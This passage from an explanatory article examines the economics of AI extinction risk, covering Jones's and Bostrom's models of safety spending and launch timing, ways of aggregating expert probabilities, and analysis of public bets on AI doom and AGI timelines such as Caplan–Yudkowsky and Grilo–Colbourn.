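So a 1% chance of extinction by 2036 justifies more than seven times as much spending each year as a 1% chance by 2101. These amounts are for removing the whole risk, and a programme that removes a tenth of it is worth a tenth as much. Few of today's adults will be alive in 2101, so much of the value in the last row belongs to people who haven't been born, which raises the question of whether to count their lives.

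### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts by comparing AI with Covid-19. The pandemic had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit the deaths. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous, so similar spending might be reasonable. Jones admits that nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount for Covid.

In his model, a society chooses what share of its income to spend on safety for a number of years, after which a single extinction risk either happens or doesn't. The main version makes these assumptions:

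- The risk is 1% if society spends nothing, and it comes after ten years.
- Half of the risk can't be removed at any price.
- Spending one entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest, and each extra dollar achieves less than the one before.
- Future generations count for nothing.

In a March 2025 draft, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.67%. The best share is 16.9% if the risk is five years away and 10.2% if it is 20 years away. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs, but was zero in a third of them. In the published chapter (2025), Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases considered.

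However, the draft's main result fails a simple check. A year's GDP is $85,000 per person. Under Jones's assumptions, spending all of it would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. Even the first dollar, which reduces the risk most, returns about 40 cents in benefits. The draft's formula appears to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one year.

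Counting the cost of every year changes the answers a lot. The best spending is then zero until the risk passes about 2.4%, and it reaches about 8% of GDP a year at a risk of 5%. Jones also tried counting one future generation, the same size as the present one, which raised his answer for a 1% risk to 29.5% of GDP. Counting every year's cost lowers that to about 5%.

Large spending is therefore justified only if the risk is higher, if we give some weight to future people, or if the risk can be reduced more cheaply. Cheaper reduction is quite possible, since Jones had no data on what safety spending achieves, and a year's GDP is an enormous sum to spend on lowering the risk by a quarter of a percentage point.

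### How much risk to accept for growth

An earlier paper takes the danger as given and asks when the benefits of AI are worth it. In the first model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year that society uses it. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption. It is worth using AI for another year as long as

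growth rate / yearly extinction risk > value of a year of life, in years of consumption

The left side is 10 and the right side starts at 6, so society should start running the AI. But the right side rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the left side is 5 and society shouldn't start at all.

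In the second model, society takes a single gamble and then enjoys the results permanently. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting:

| | 10% growth | 10% growth, and death rates halve | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ near 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a year of life, so even infinite wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk. Longer lives raise it a lot, because a person who expects to live 200 years instead of 100 gets twice as many good years, and the limit on each year's value doesn't limit the total.

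These cutoffs compare using AI now with never using it. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends the model so that society can pause for safety work and the economy can grow from other sources. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk.

### The price of a delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) studies the choice between launching superintelligence now and launching it later. He compares it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because about 170,000 people die every day and a well-behaved superintelligence might cure ageing. He considers only the effects on people already alive.

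Suppose people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is the life expectancy if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, launching gives people more expected years of life whenever the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

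Waiting complicates the choice because safety research may lower the risk. Let P be the risk if the launch happens now, and r the rate at which safety work shrinks it. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before a launch and m₁ the chance after a successful one, so that a successful launch gives a person 1/m₁ more years on average. For each year of waiting:

- People lose m₀(1 − P)/m₁ expected years, because some die before a launch that would have saved them.
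- They gain rP/m₁ expected years, because the launch is safer.
- They also live through the year of waiting, a gain of about one year.

Setting the loss equal to the gains and solving for P gives the break-even risk:

P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

It is better to wait if the risk is above P* and to launch if it is below. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(0.9), or 0.105, and P* is 0.0243/0.130, or about 19%.

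| Risk removed each year | Break-even risk | Best delay if the risk is 20% now | If it is 50% now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Delays are short when safety work progresses very slowly, because waiting achieves little, and when it progresses very quickly, because the work is soon finished.

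The results depend heavily on m₀. An average of 40 remaining years doesn't mean that one person in 40 dies each year, since most deaths come late in life. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year, not 2.5%. At that rate, with safety work removing 10% of the risk a year, the break-even risk falls from 19% to about 6%. A society facing a 20% risk should then wait up to 11 years instead of eight months. (The true figure is somewhat lower, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.)

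In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. The best plan is then often to move quickly towards AGI and pause for a few months or years before using it widely. The old and the sick gain most from an early launch, because they are less able to wait than healthy young people. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as by pushing development into secret military projects, and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

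In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. Another critic commented on the paper that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think counting only existing people is the right view overall, but that it might be part of a more plausible one.

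### Which probability belongs in the sum

Expected loss is proportional to probability, so doubling the risk doubles what it is worth paying to remove it. This makes the choice between a group's mean and its median important. When AI Impacts asked researchers about extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years, the median was 5% and the mean 14.4%. Imagine a programme that would remove a tenth of this risk for $1,000 a person each year, and value disempowerment as if it were death:

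| | Risk | Risk removed | Value per person | Value per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 0.5 points | $50,000 | $500 |
| Mean | 14.4% | 1.44 points | $144,000 | $1,440 |

A government that uses the median should reject the programme, and one that uses the mean should pay for it.

The mean suits expected-value calculations if every respondent's view deserves equal weight. But careless answers can inflate it, and the respondents may not be the people a government would choose to trust. It would be better to check the extreme answers and decide how much weight each group deserves before averaging than to switch to the median because it looks more reasonable.

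A government should also average its advisers' probabilities before choosing a policy, rather than average the policies they would choose. Suppose one adviser sees no risk and another sees a 5% risk. In the corrected version of Jones's model, the first would spend nothing and the second about 8% of GDP a year, which averages to 4%. But their average probability is 2.5%, barely above the level at which any spending is worthwhile, and the best spending for that risk is about 0.6% of GDP a year.

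The input to Jones's model is the risk if society spends nothing on safety. Forecasters usually give the risk they expect after allowing for what governments and companies will do. If a forecaster says 0.5% because she expects a large safety programme, and the government cancels the programme because her forecast is low, the risk will be higher than 0.5%. To judge a programme, a government needs a forecast of the risk with the programme and another without it.

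### Rules with a threshold

A simpler approach is to act on any risk above a fixed level, such as a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. Officials then don't have to put a price on lives or choose a discount rate, and outsiders can easily check whether they followed the rule. Saeri and colleagues used 10% only as a reference level for comparing the 24 AI risks in their Delphi study. They warn that it isn't an objective threshold, and that small changes in the definition of harm could move some risks across it.

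Such a rule does not account for the size of the harm. A 10% chance of an accident that kills a million people means 100,000 expected deaths, while a 1% chance of human extinction means 80 million, but only the accident passes the threshold. The rule also does not account for partial progress. The Delphi experts expected practical precautions to remove more than two-fifths of the risk of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, yet that risk was still one of five above 10%.

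The result also depends on the period chosen. A steady hazard of 2% a year gives a 9.6% chance within five years, so it never triggers the rule, even though the chance over 20 years is 33%. The rule also doesn't account for what action would cost or achieve. A government could spend heavily on a 12% risk it can do little about while neglecting an 8% risk it could halve cheaply.

Bostrom's break-even risk is also a threshold, but it is calculated, so it changes when the facts change. If the rate of safety progress rose from 10% to 50% a year, the acceptable risk would fall from 19% to 3.4%. A 20% limit written into law would not reflect that change.

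### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Maximizing expected value can lead to absurd choices when the stakes have no limit. Suppose a stranger says that giving him $1,000 has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a billion billion future lives. The expected gain is a million lives, far more than any ordinary charity could save with the money. If the listener doubts the probability, the stranger can claim more lives to make up for it.

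One reply is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, but people could then ignore any risk, however large, by dividing it into enough small parts. Another is that a larger claim should usually be less believable, so the probability should fall as the stranger raises the number of lives. This is sensible, but nobody knows how fast the probability should fall.

The problem is much smaller for a government that counts only living people and values each life at $10 million. Removing a one-in-a-million risk is then worth only $10 a person. Shulman and Thornley recommend roughly this approach in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They argue that giving full weight to all future generations would require governments to reduce existential risk even if people today had to make extreme sacrifices, and that no democracy could accept this. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending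 much more on preventing catastrophes. That depends on finding measures that work at a reasonable price, as the check on Jones's model suggests.

Neither limiting the stakes nor calculating precisely can make up for invented probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2% in one question format and 1 in 30 million in another. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing the risk is worth $200,000 a person by the first answer and 33 cents by the second.

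### Future people and discounting

Counting future generations changes the advice about delay even more than the advice about spending. If nearly all the value at stake lies in the far future, individual deaths during a delay hardly affect the total. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year and disappears after a successful launch. If safety work removes 10% of the risk a year, setting m₀ to 0.001 and m₁ to zero in the break-even formula gives a break-even risk of 0.9% instead of 19%. From a starting risk of 20%, the best delay is 29 years.

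*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) also weighs the risk of deploying AI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be worth taking for humanity as a whole, and notes that selfish people should accept an even higher risk.

Discounting has little effect on risks in 2030 but a large effect on risks in 2100. At 3% a year, preventing a death 75 years from now is worth about a ninth as much as preventing one today, and at 1% it is worth nearly half as much. Some philosophers object that a death matters equally whenever it happens. Defenders of discounting can reply that money invested now will grow, so a society may save more lives by spending it later. That argument fails for extinction, since no later society would be left to spend the money.

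Caring more about the future can lower or raise the risk a society should accept, depending on whether AI reduces death rates. In Jones's 2023 model with infinite consumption and a γ of 2, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI has no effect on death rates. If AI halves death rates, a lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. This result depends on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, which Jones acknowledges many people would disagree with.

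### Acting without good numbers

Several inputs to these models are close to guesses, including how much risk a dollar of safety work removes. Running a model millions of times with different inputs shows how much the answer varies, but the modeller still has to choose the range for each input. Jones's average of 8.1% would have been different with other ranges.

A decision-maker can avoid some of the guesswork by calculating how much a programme would have to lower the risk to justify its cost. If each life is valued at $10 million, a programme that costs 0.1% of GDP for ten years, or about $850 a person in total, breaks even by lowering the risk of extinction by 0.0085 percentage points. Experts may be able to say whether a programme would do at least that much, even if they can't agree whether the total risk is 1% or 10%.

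Governments can also pay for better information before they make a choice they can't reverse. Bostrom models safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail, with the launch date chosen based on the results. In one scenario, using the tests lengthens the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In others, good results allow an earlier launch. The tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to delay a launch when a system fails.

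## How does a bet on the end of the world by a fixed date work?

Someone who expects human extinction has no reason to accept an ordinary bet on it, because she would be dead before she could collect. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), the economist Bryan Caplan explains that the optimist, who expects the world to survive, therefore pays first. The pessimist can spend the money before any catastrophe, and if people are still here on an agreed date, she pays back more than she received.

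Bets on technology or growth don't need this arrangement, because whichever side wins can be alive to collect. In August 2026, for example, Will MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 that US output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026).

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more elaborate version in 2007. Someone who expected the apocalypse in 2020 would receive a payment every year until then, and afterwards would pay back twice as much every year until 2030. According to Maxwell's *2007 Articles/Summaries*, Yudkowsky later realised that this wouldn't work. The problem is that people who swap money now for money later tend to settle on something close to the going interest rate, whatever they think about the apocalypse. The bets people have made since then have run into the same problem.

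### Three bets

In January 2017 Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms Caplan published, he wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface. The bet is therefore on extinction, not catastrophes in general, and Yudkowsky would still owe the money after a disaster that killed 90% of humanity.

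The terms also make Caplan the winner if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI they control, but that clause can't affect the money because he couldn't collect. He said he would have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause, for the same reason.

The second bet is much larger. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes how Vasco Grilo looked for someone very worried about AI to bet against. Grilo had given 78% of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to think that animal welfare was a better cause. He put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and would bring a roughly 90% chance of doom.

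In spring 2024 Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, he must pay €20,000 in January 2028 to Grilo or an organisation Grilo chooses. The sum rises with American consumer prices from April 2024, so 12% inflation would make it €22,400.

Caplan and Colbourn made the third bet in the first half of 2026. Caplan paid $250, and Colbourn owes $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030.

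If the pessimist repays m times the original sum after T years, the optimist earns m^(1/T) − 1 a year. All three bets double the money, but over very different periods:

| Bet | Optimist pays | Pessimist owes, before inflation | Years | Return per year after inflation, if repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | 13.0 | 5.5% |
| Grilo–Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 | 21% |
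| Caplan–Colbourn | $250 | $500 | 3.6 to 4.0 | 19–21% |

Caplan calls the third bet a much better deal for him than the first. At the first bet's 5.5% return, Colbourn would owe about $306 instead of $500. Caplan thinks worried people should also find the new bet more attractive, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

### What the optimist needs to believe

The optimist could have invested the money instead. Grilo assumes that shares return 5% a year after inflation, so €10,000 would become about 1.05^3.67 × €10,000, or €12,000, by January 2028. The bet promises €20,000. It is therefore worthwhile if the chance of full repayment is above 12,000/20,000, or 60%. More generally, if q is the chance of repayment and i is the return elsewhere, the optimist gains on average when

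q × m > (1 + i)^T

Grilo expected to receive about 90% of the money, or €18,000 on average, which is €6,000 more than the shares would give him.

The first bet is much less generous by this test. At 5% a year, $100 grows to $188 in 13 years, so Caplan would need a 94% chance of repayment. If the best safe return were 2%, he would need only 65%. He therefore described it as mainly a bet that interest rates, after inflation, would stay below 5.5%.

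Grilo's one-in-ten-million estimate had almost no effect on this calculation. Suppose an optimist thinks Colbourn is 90% likely to pay if the world survives. The bet is then worthwhile if survival is at least 67% likely, so even someone who put the chance of extinction by the end of 2027 at nearly one in three could reasonably take it. Some readers who described themselves as concerned about AI offered to take Grilo's side.

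### Why a loan is usually better for the pessimist

When Caplan announced the first bet, the economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either.

Zach Stein-Perlman made this objection to Colbourn's bet with Grilo. He argued that Colbourn could do strictly better by borrowing 10,000, giving it to PauseAI and repaying about 15,000 in four years, even at a high interest rate. Leaving inflation aside, these are the amounts that Colbourn would repay on average:

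| Chance that the world ends first | Expected repayment, bet | Expected repayment, loan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €18,000 | €13,500 |
| 50% | €10,000 | €7,500 |
| 90% | €2,000 | €1,500 |

The loan costs a quarter less than the bet in every row. If b is the yearly interest rate, the loan is cheaper whenever (1 + b)^T is less than m, whatever the probability of doom. Any loan below 21% a year after inflation is cheaper than Colbourn's bet with Grilo.

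Colbourn replied that he couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income. He could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10% a year, but the rate might rise above 15% and he might lose the assets he pledged. But after the 3.7 years of Grilo's bet, he would owe about €14,200 at 10% or €16,700 at 15%, both well below €20,000 plus inflation. Over the five years of the bets he preferred, a loan at 15% would also double the debt, so his argument is stronger for those bets.

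Stein-Perlman also suggested a way to borrow through the stock market. A person with $20,000 in shares could sell them, keep $10,000 to spend, and combine the other $10,000 with a $10,000 loan to buy $20,000 of shares. Colbourn objected that this is risky and has fees of its own. If the shares fell by half, they would be worth only as much as the debt, and the lender would sell them.

Grilo thought the bet could still be worth taking when cheap loans were available. Lenders charge more as a person borrows more, so in his view someone sufficiently worried should borrow from banks until further loans cost as much as the bet, and then use both. This is right for a person who has already reached that point, as Colbourn may have, but most people who can borrow from a bank haven't.

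### Money that the pessimist never spends

Yudkowsky, who had taken such a bet himself, criticised Colbourn's bet in an exchange on X. According to readers of Grilo's post, Yudkowsky objected that Colbourn gains nothing if he sets aside the money he might have to repay.

Suppose a pessimist has €20,000 in savings, wants PauseAI to have €10,000, and is determined to honour the bet. If she bets, PauseAI gets €10,000 from the optimist, but she has to keep her €20,000 untouched until 2028 and then hand it over, unless the world has ended. If she doesn't bet, she can give PauseAI €10,000 from her savings and use the other €10,000 as she likes. PauseAI receives the same amount either way, and she is €10,000 better off without the bet, whether or not the world ends.

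One of Colbourn's two replies was that he saw about a 50% chance of surviving beyond the next five years, so he planned to keep about half his money for the long term anyway. But he would have to pay out on the bet if the world survived, which is the case he is saving that money for.

His other reply was that he expected his investments, mostly start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double if the world survived. If the savings triple, the pessimist who bets does end up ahead. She has €60,000 and repays €20,000, which leaves €40,000, while the one who gave away half of her savings has only €30,000. However, the gain comes from investing borrowed money, and anybody so confident in their investments would want to borrow for them even if they thought extinction was impossible. Stein-Perlman described this as a bet on high returns and not really on doom.

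The bet makes most sense for a pessimist who has little saved, spends the optimist's money at once and expects to repay out of later earnings. She gets something she could not otherwise have had before the deadline. However, she is also the kind of borrower an optimist would least like to lend to.

### Getting the pessimist to pay

A commenter on the first bet, Ted Sanders, pointed out that Caplan needed the world to survive, interest rates to stay low, and both men or their estates to remember the bet in 2030 and settle it. Sanders thought the last condition mattered most. Under the terms, if Yudkowsky dies, whoever inherits most from him also inherits the debt, provided they receive more than $200 of value from him.

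The pessimist's own beliefs make her more likely to default. One reader of Grilo's post argued that someone who expects the world to end within four years, and who thinks money could help prevent it, should spend everything and worry about her reputation if she survives. The risk of default also grows if AI starts to look more threatening during the bet, because the pessimist then has more reason to spend what she owes.

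Colbourn rejected this. He put the chance of doom at perhaps 60%, and said that even at 90% he would not break his word, because people taking short-term gains at everyone else's expense had created the danger. Grilo was reassured partly because the money was going to a cause and not to Colbourn. He also expected AI risk to look much the same at the end of the bet as at the beginning, so Colbourn would have little new reason to default.

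For readers who wanted more than a promise, Colbourn considered several kinds of security:

- **His rental house.** He had heard, from someone who consulted a lawyer, that the contract would not be enforceable.
- **Escrow.** A third party would hold the money until the deadline, but both sides would have to trust the third party, and the money would be out of use for years.
- **A smart contract.** This is a program that holds cryptocurrency and releases it automatically. He would have to lock up much more than he owed, in case the currency's price collapsed.

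Yudkowsky's objection applies again to escrow and smart contracts. They protect the optimist by preventing the pessimist from spending the money, but she made the bet so that she could spend it. A house is better in this respect because she can keep living in it or rent it out, but a court might treat the arrangement as a mortgage and apply secured lending rules.

bruce (2025), in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, tried another route. The forum user called bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US. Separately, Colbourn promised gifts of $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, on condition that more than a billion biological humans were alive on each date. In common-law countries a person who signs a deed can be bound by her promise even if she receives nothing in return, while some jurisdictions won't enforce a wager. But bruce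 is not a lawyer, chose this form partly because it was easy to arrange, and warns that it doesn't guarantee enforcement.

The gifts add up to one and a half times the donation, a lower multiple than Grilo's, but the yearly return is also about 21% because Colbourn pays part of the money early. The first instalment also lets the donor find out whether Colbourn keeps his promise 18 months before the second is due.

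The condition is also less extreme than extinction. Colbourn would owe nothing after a disaster that left half a billion survivors, whereas under Caplan's terms the pessimist loses if anyone survives. Another reader was willing to set the threshold at five billion people, which would have made the arrangement close to a bet on a catastrophe. He doubted that this made much difference, because he thought a disaster that cut the population to five billion would probably also cut it below one billion.

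### What a bet shows about beliefs

In his bet with Grilo, Colbourn received €10,000 in 2024 and would owe twice that in 2028 if the world survived. If he cared only about money, valued it equally at both dates, could not borrow elsewhere, spent the €10,000 at once and was certain to repay, then accepting these terms would imply that he put the chance of extinction by 2028 at 50% or more. This roughly fits his stated view, since according to Grilo, Colbourn's median date for human extinction was slightly after January 2028.

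However, Colbourn said his main aim in betting was to reduce the danger, and that the bet would succeed if the attention it attracted persuaded even one more person to take near-term doom as seriously as he did. He also thought that money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do much more good than twice as much in 2028. Someone could believe that because she thinks campaigns must start early to succeed, and she should then accept the terms even if she sees no chance of extinction before the deadline.

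One reader thought it slightly bad to present a bet as a statement of belief when the bettor expects to lose money on it but hopes to gain from the publicity. Colbourn answered that he did not expect to lose, because he saw an even chance of never having to repay and hoped his investments would do well. The publicity still makes the bet harder to interpret, because a campaigner who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% might pay a few thousand euros for the attention.

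Yudkowsky's bet is weaker evidence still. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against the program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and the other against Donald Trump becoming president. Caplan kept winning his bets, so Yudkowsky proposed, half as a joke, to use Caplan's luck to save the world by having him bet on its survival. Yudkowsky stressed that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about AI. The stake was also small. Another commenter, Silas Barta, observed that $100 over 13 years is not a costly way to show sincerity.

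We also can't tell from these bets how many people share the pessimists' views, because Colbourn is the pessimist in Grilo's bet, Caplan's second bet and the gift deed. Several people offered to bet against him, some with large sums, but he would have preferred an opponent who wanted AI to go faster. He thought a bet against someone who already considered AI dangerous sent a weaker message.

A bet can test the danger separately from the date. One commenter on Caplan's announcement had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. In return, Yudkowsky would owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a superintelligent AI that doesn't share human goals and the world survives. Ignoring interest, the commenter gains on average if this has more than a 1% chance of happening. He loses his $10 if no such AI ever appears, however safe it would have been, and he said this was his main worry.

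Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, measured belief in a dated apocalypse more cleanly. The Christian broadcaster Harold Camping had predicted that the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011, after which money would have no value to anyone. In the weeks before, the researchers offered his followers a choice between $5 immediately and various sums of up to $500 four weeks later. Nearly all preferred the $5 to any later amount. Members of the Seventh-day Adventist Church, who have a similar theology but attached no importance to that date, showed only ordinary impatience.

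A person who prefers $5 now to $500 in four weeks acts as if money had less than a 1% chance of being useful by then. The choices were private, so publicity could not have been a motive. The researchers paid in both cases, so the believers could not default.

A similar experiment about AI would be harder because it would have to run for years, and people's choices could then depend on their borrowing rates instead of their forecasts. Suppose a worried person could choose $100 now or $134 in three years, and could also borrow at 10% a year. She should choose the $134 however worried she is, because she can borrow $100 to spend now and, if the world survives, use the $134 to repay the $133 she owes.

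### Should worried people be borrowing heavily?

Caplan says that people who took a prediction of AI doom seriously would "obviously" borrow massively to enjoy their final years, but that he has never met anyone predicting doom who claims to be doing so. Whether his criticism is fair depends on how much they would expect to gain by borrowing, which a short calculation can show.

Take someone who spends about the same amount every year. If she borrows an extra dollar at an interest rate of b, she spends a dollar more this year and has 1 + b less to spend next year, provided there is a next year. Let h be the hazard rate, here the chance that the world ends within the year. Borrowing helps her only if

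(1 − h) × (1 + b) < 1

so the highest rate worth paying is h/(1 − h). The next table applies this to forecasts of different strength, treating the hazard as constant:

| Chance that the world ends | Hazard rate | Highest interest rate worth paying, after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% within ten years | 1.0% a year | 1.1% a year |
| 50% within ten years | 6.7% | 7.2% |
| 50% by January 2028, seen from spring 2024 | 17% | 21% |
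| 90% within four years | 44% | 78% |

The first row is close to Evan Hubinger's forecast, and few people can borrow that cheaply. So someone who takes a 10% risk of extinction very seriously has no reason to borrow because of it. She has far more reason to try to prevent extinction, since a loan wouldn't lower the risk.

The second row is close to the view of Nate Soares. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares puts the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even. A 401(k) is an American retirement account. At exactly even odds, saving isn't worthwhile at a return below 7.2%, and borrowing isn't worthwhile at a rate above it. Many people face returns and interest rates on either side of that figure, so they would do best to stop saving without starting to borrow, which is much like what Soares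 has done. (The calculation is too hard on saving, because a person with no pension would have much less to spend in old age and would value each dollar more.)

A reader of the forum LessWrong urged the same caution in reply to the post *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna, 2026). The reader said that even a person with an 80% chance of dying within two years needs a plan for the other 20%, because in that case she has her whole life ahead of her. This is a good reason to limit the debt, but with odds that bad, some borrowing would still make sense at almost any ordinary interest rate.

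Lenders also limit borrowing as a way to make this bet. They want proof of income or collateral, and most personal loans require monthly payments that start immediately. Someone who takes out a four-year loan expecting the world to end in the fourth year will have repaid most of the loan by then.

Caplan's charge does have force against the last two rows. People who really think the world has at least a 50% chance of ending within a few years should want to borrow at rates most of them could get. Colbourn comes close to doing so. He has borrowed against his cryptocurrency and offered to take bets of up to $250,000, with a rental house he could sell if he lost. But he wanted the money for preventing the end of the world, and someone with that aim can be serious about their forecast without spending anything on enjoying the time left.

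## When is a bet on AI timing favourable, given a median?

If someone's median date for an event is earlier than a deadline, she thinks the event will probably happen by then, so an even-money bet that it will should earn her money on average. With a 55% chance of winning, a €10,000 bet has an expected profit of 0.55 × €10,000 − 0.45 × €10,000 = €1,000.

Vasco Grilo, who had already bet €10,000 against Greg Colbourn, made this argument to Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author. Kokotajlo expected AGI around 2027 and superintelligence within a year of it, so Grilo guessed that his median for superintelligence was about July 2028. Grilo offered to pay Kokotajlo €10,000 if superintelligence arrived by the end of 2028, and to collect €10,000 if it didn't.

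Kokotajlo objected that Grilo was offering him money after AGI in exchange for money before AGI, which he valued much more. He had already made several bets on AGI, worth about $1,000 in total, but said they weren't rational and that he had made them only to prove he was serious.

### When winnings are worth less than losses

Let p be the chance of winning an even-money bet. The bet is favourable if

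p × (value of money if you win) > (1 − p) × (value of money if you lose)

An even-money bet is worth taking only if money is worth at least (1 − p)/p as much to you if you win as if you lose, where p is your chance of winning. At a 55% chance, that is 0.45/0.55, or 82%. If Kokotajlo thought that a euro after AGI would do less than 82% as much good as a euro without AGI, he was right to refuse the bet. The value of winnings also depends on whether the loser pays and whether the winner is alive to collect.

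A bettor can make up for less valuable winnings by asking for a later deadline, which raises her chance of winning, or for better odds:

| Value of a dollar if you win, relative to one if you lose | Chance of winning needed at even money | Winnings needed per dollar staked, at a 55% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | $0.82 |
| 82% | 55% | $1.00 |
| 50% | 67% | $1.64 |
| 25% | 80% | $3.27 |
| 10% | 91% | $8.18 |

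Moving the deadline later doesn't help much if the bettor expects money to be worth very little after superintelligence. If Kokotajlo thought it would be worth a tenth as much, he would need a 91% chance of winning for an even-money bet to be favourable. In January 2026, his 90th percentile for superintelligence was 2195, so the deadline would have to be even later than that.

In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, Grilo (2025) made the offer public, with $10,000 on each side. He accepted that it would be worse for people who thought they were less likely to be paid if they won. In his example, someone has a 60% chance of winning and an 80% chance of being paid if she wins, but would certainly pay if she lost. Her expected profit is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 8% of the stake, or $800.

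One reader replied that if superintelligence came by 2028 he would probably be dead, and if it didn't he would owe $10,000. Grilo agreed that no deadline would make the bet profitable for someone pessimistic enough. But he thought the most likely reason people were refusing the bet was that they didn't really believe in short timelines. Their refusals are weak evidence of that, because many people who expect superintelligence soon also expect it to kill them or make their money useless.

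Another reader suggested that donations might do more good now than in 2029. Grilo answered that donors should move money between years until an extra dollar does equal good in each. But moving money from 2029 to 2025 does not move it from a world without superintelligence to a world with it, so the value of money could still be very different in those two worlds.

Some people expect capital to matter more after AGI, because machines will do the work people are now paid to do. Someone with this view could accept an even-money bet with less than a 50% chance of winning.

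### Paying in something other than cash

Adjusting a bet for inflation preserves what the money can buy, but the sum may still seem trivial if the winner has become much richer. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan describes a bet with Matthew Barnett that addresses this by tying the stakes to the stock market. If world output rises at least 30% above its previous peak in a single year before 2043, Caplan pays Barnett what $2,000 invested in the S&P 500 share index in July 2023 would then be worth. Otherwise, Barnett pays Caplan the value of $500 invested on the same day. Tying the stakes to shares wouldn't help someone who expects to be dead when the bet is settled.

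Kokotajlo had already looked for bets that would benefit him before AGI. In *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines*, he proposed giving money to someone who expected AGI later. In return, that person would promise that, if they came to share his view, they would publicly admit he had been right and give him a platform. He acknowledged that the other person would decide whether he had been right and would have a reason to say no. He also considered paying for two-hour conversations about their disagreement.

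Kokotajlo later made an agreement with another forecaster that involved no money. He thought that within four years AI assistants could probably replace the engineers he needed for his experiments, while the other forecaster thought it would probably take more than 15 years. They agreed that whoever was wrong after four years would move towards the other's view.

### Odds and the rest of the curve

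A median tells a forecaster only whether to take an even-money bet with a deadline at that date. For any other deadline or odds, she needs her cumulative probability F at the deadline. If she stakes S to win W, and money is worth the same to her either way, the bet is favourable when

F(deadline) > S / (S + W)

Suppose Ines and Jonas both have a median of the end of 2030 for AGI:

| AGI by the end of | Ines | Jonas |
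|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
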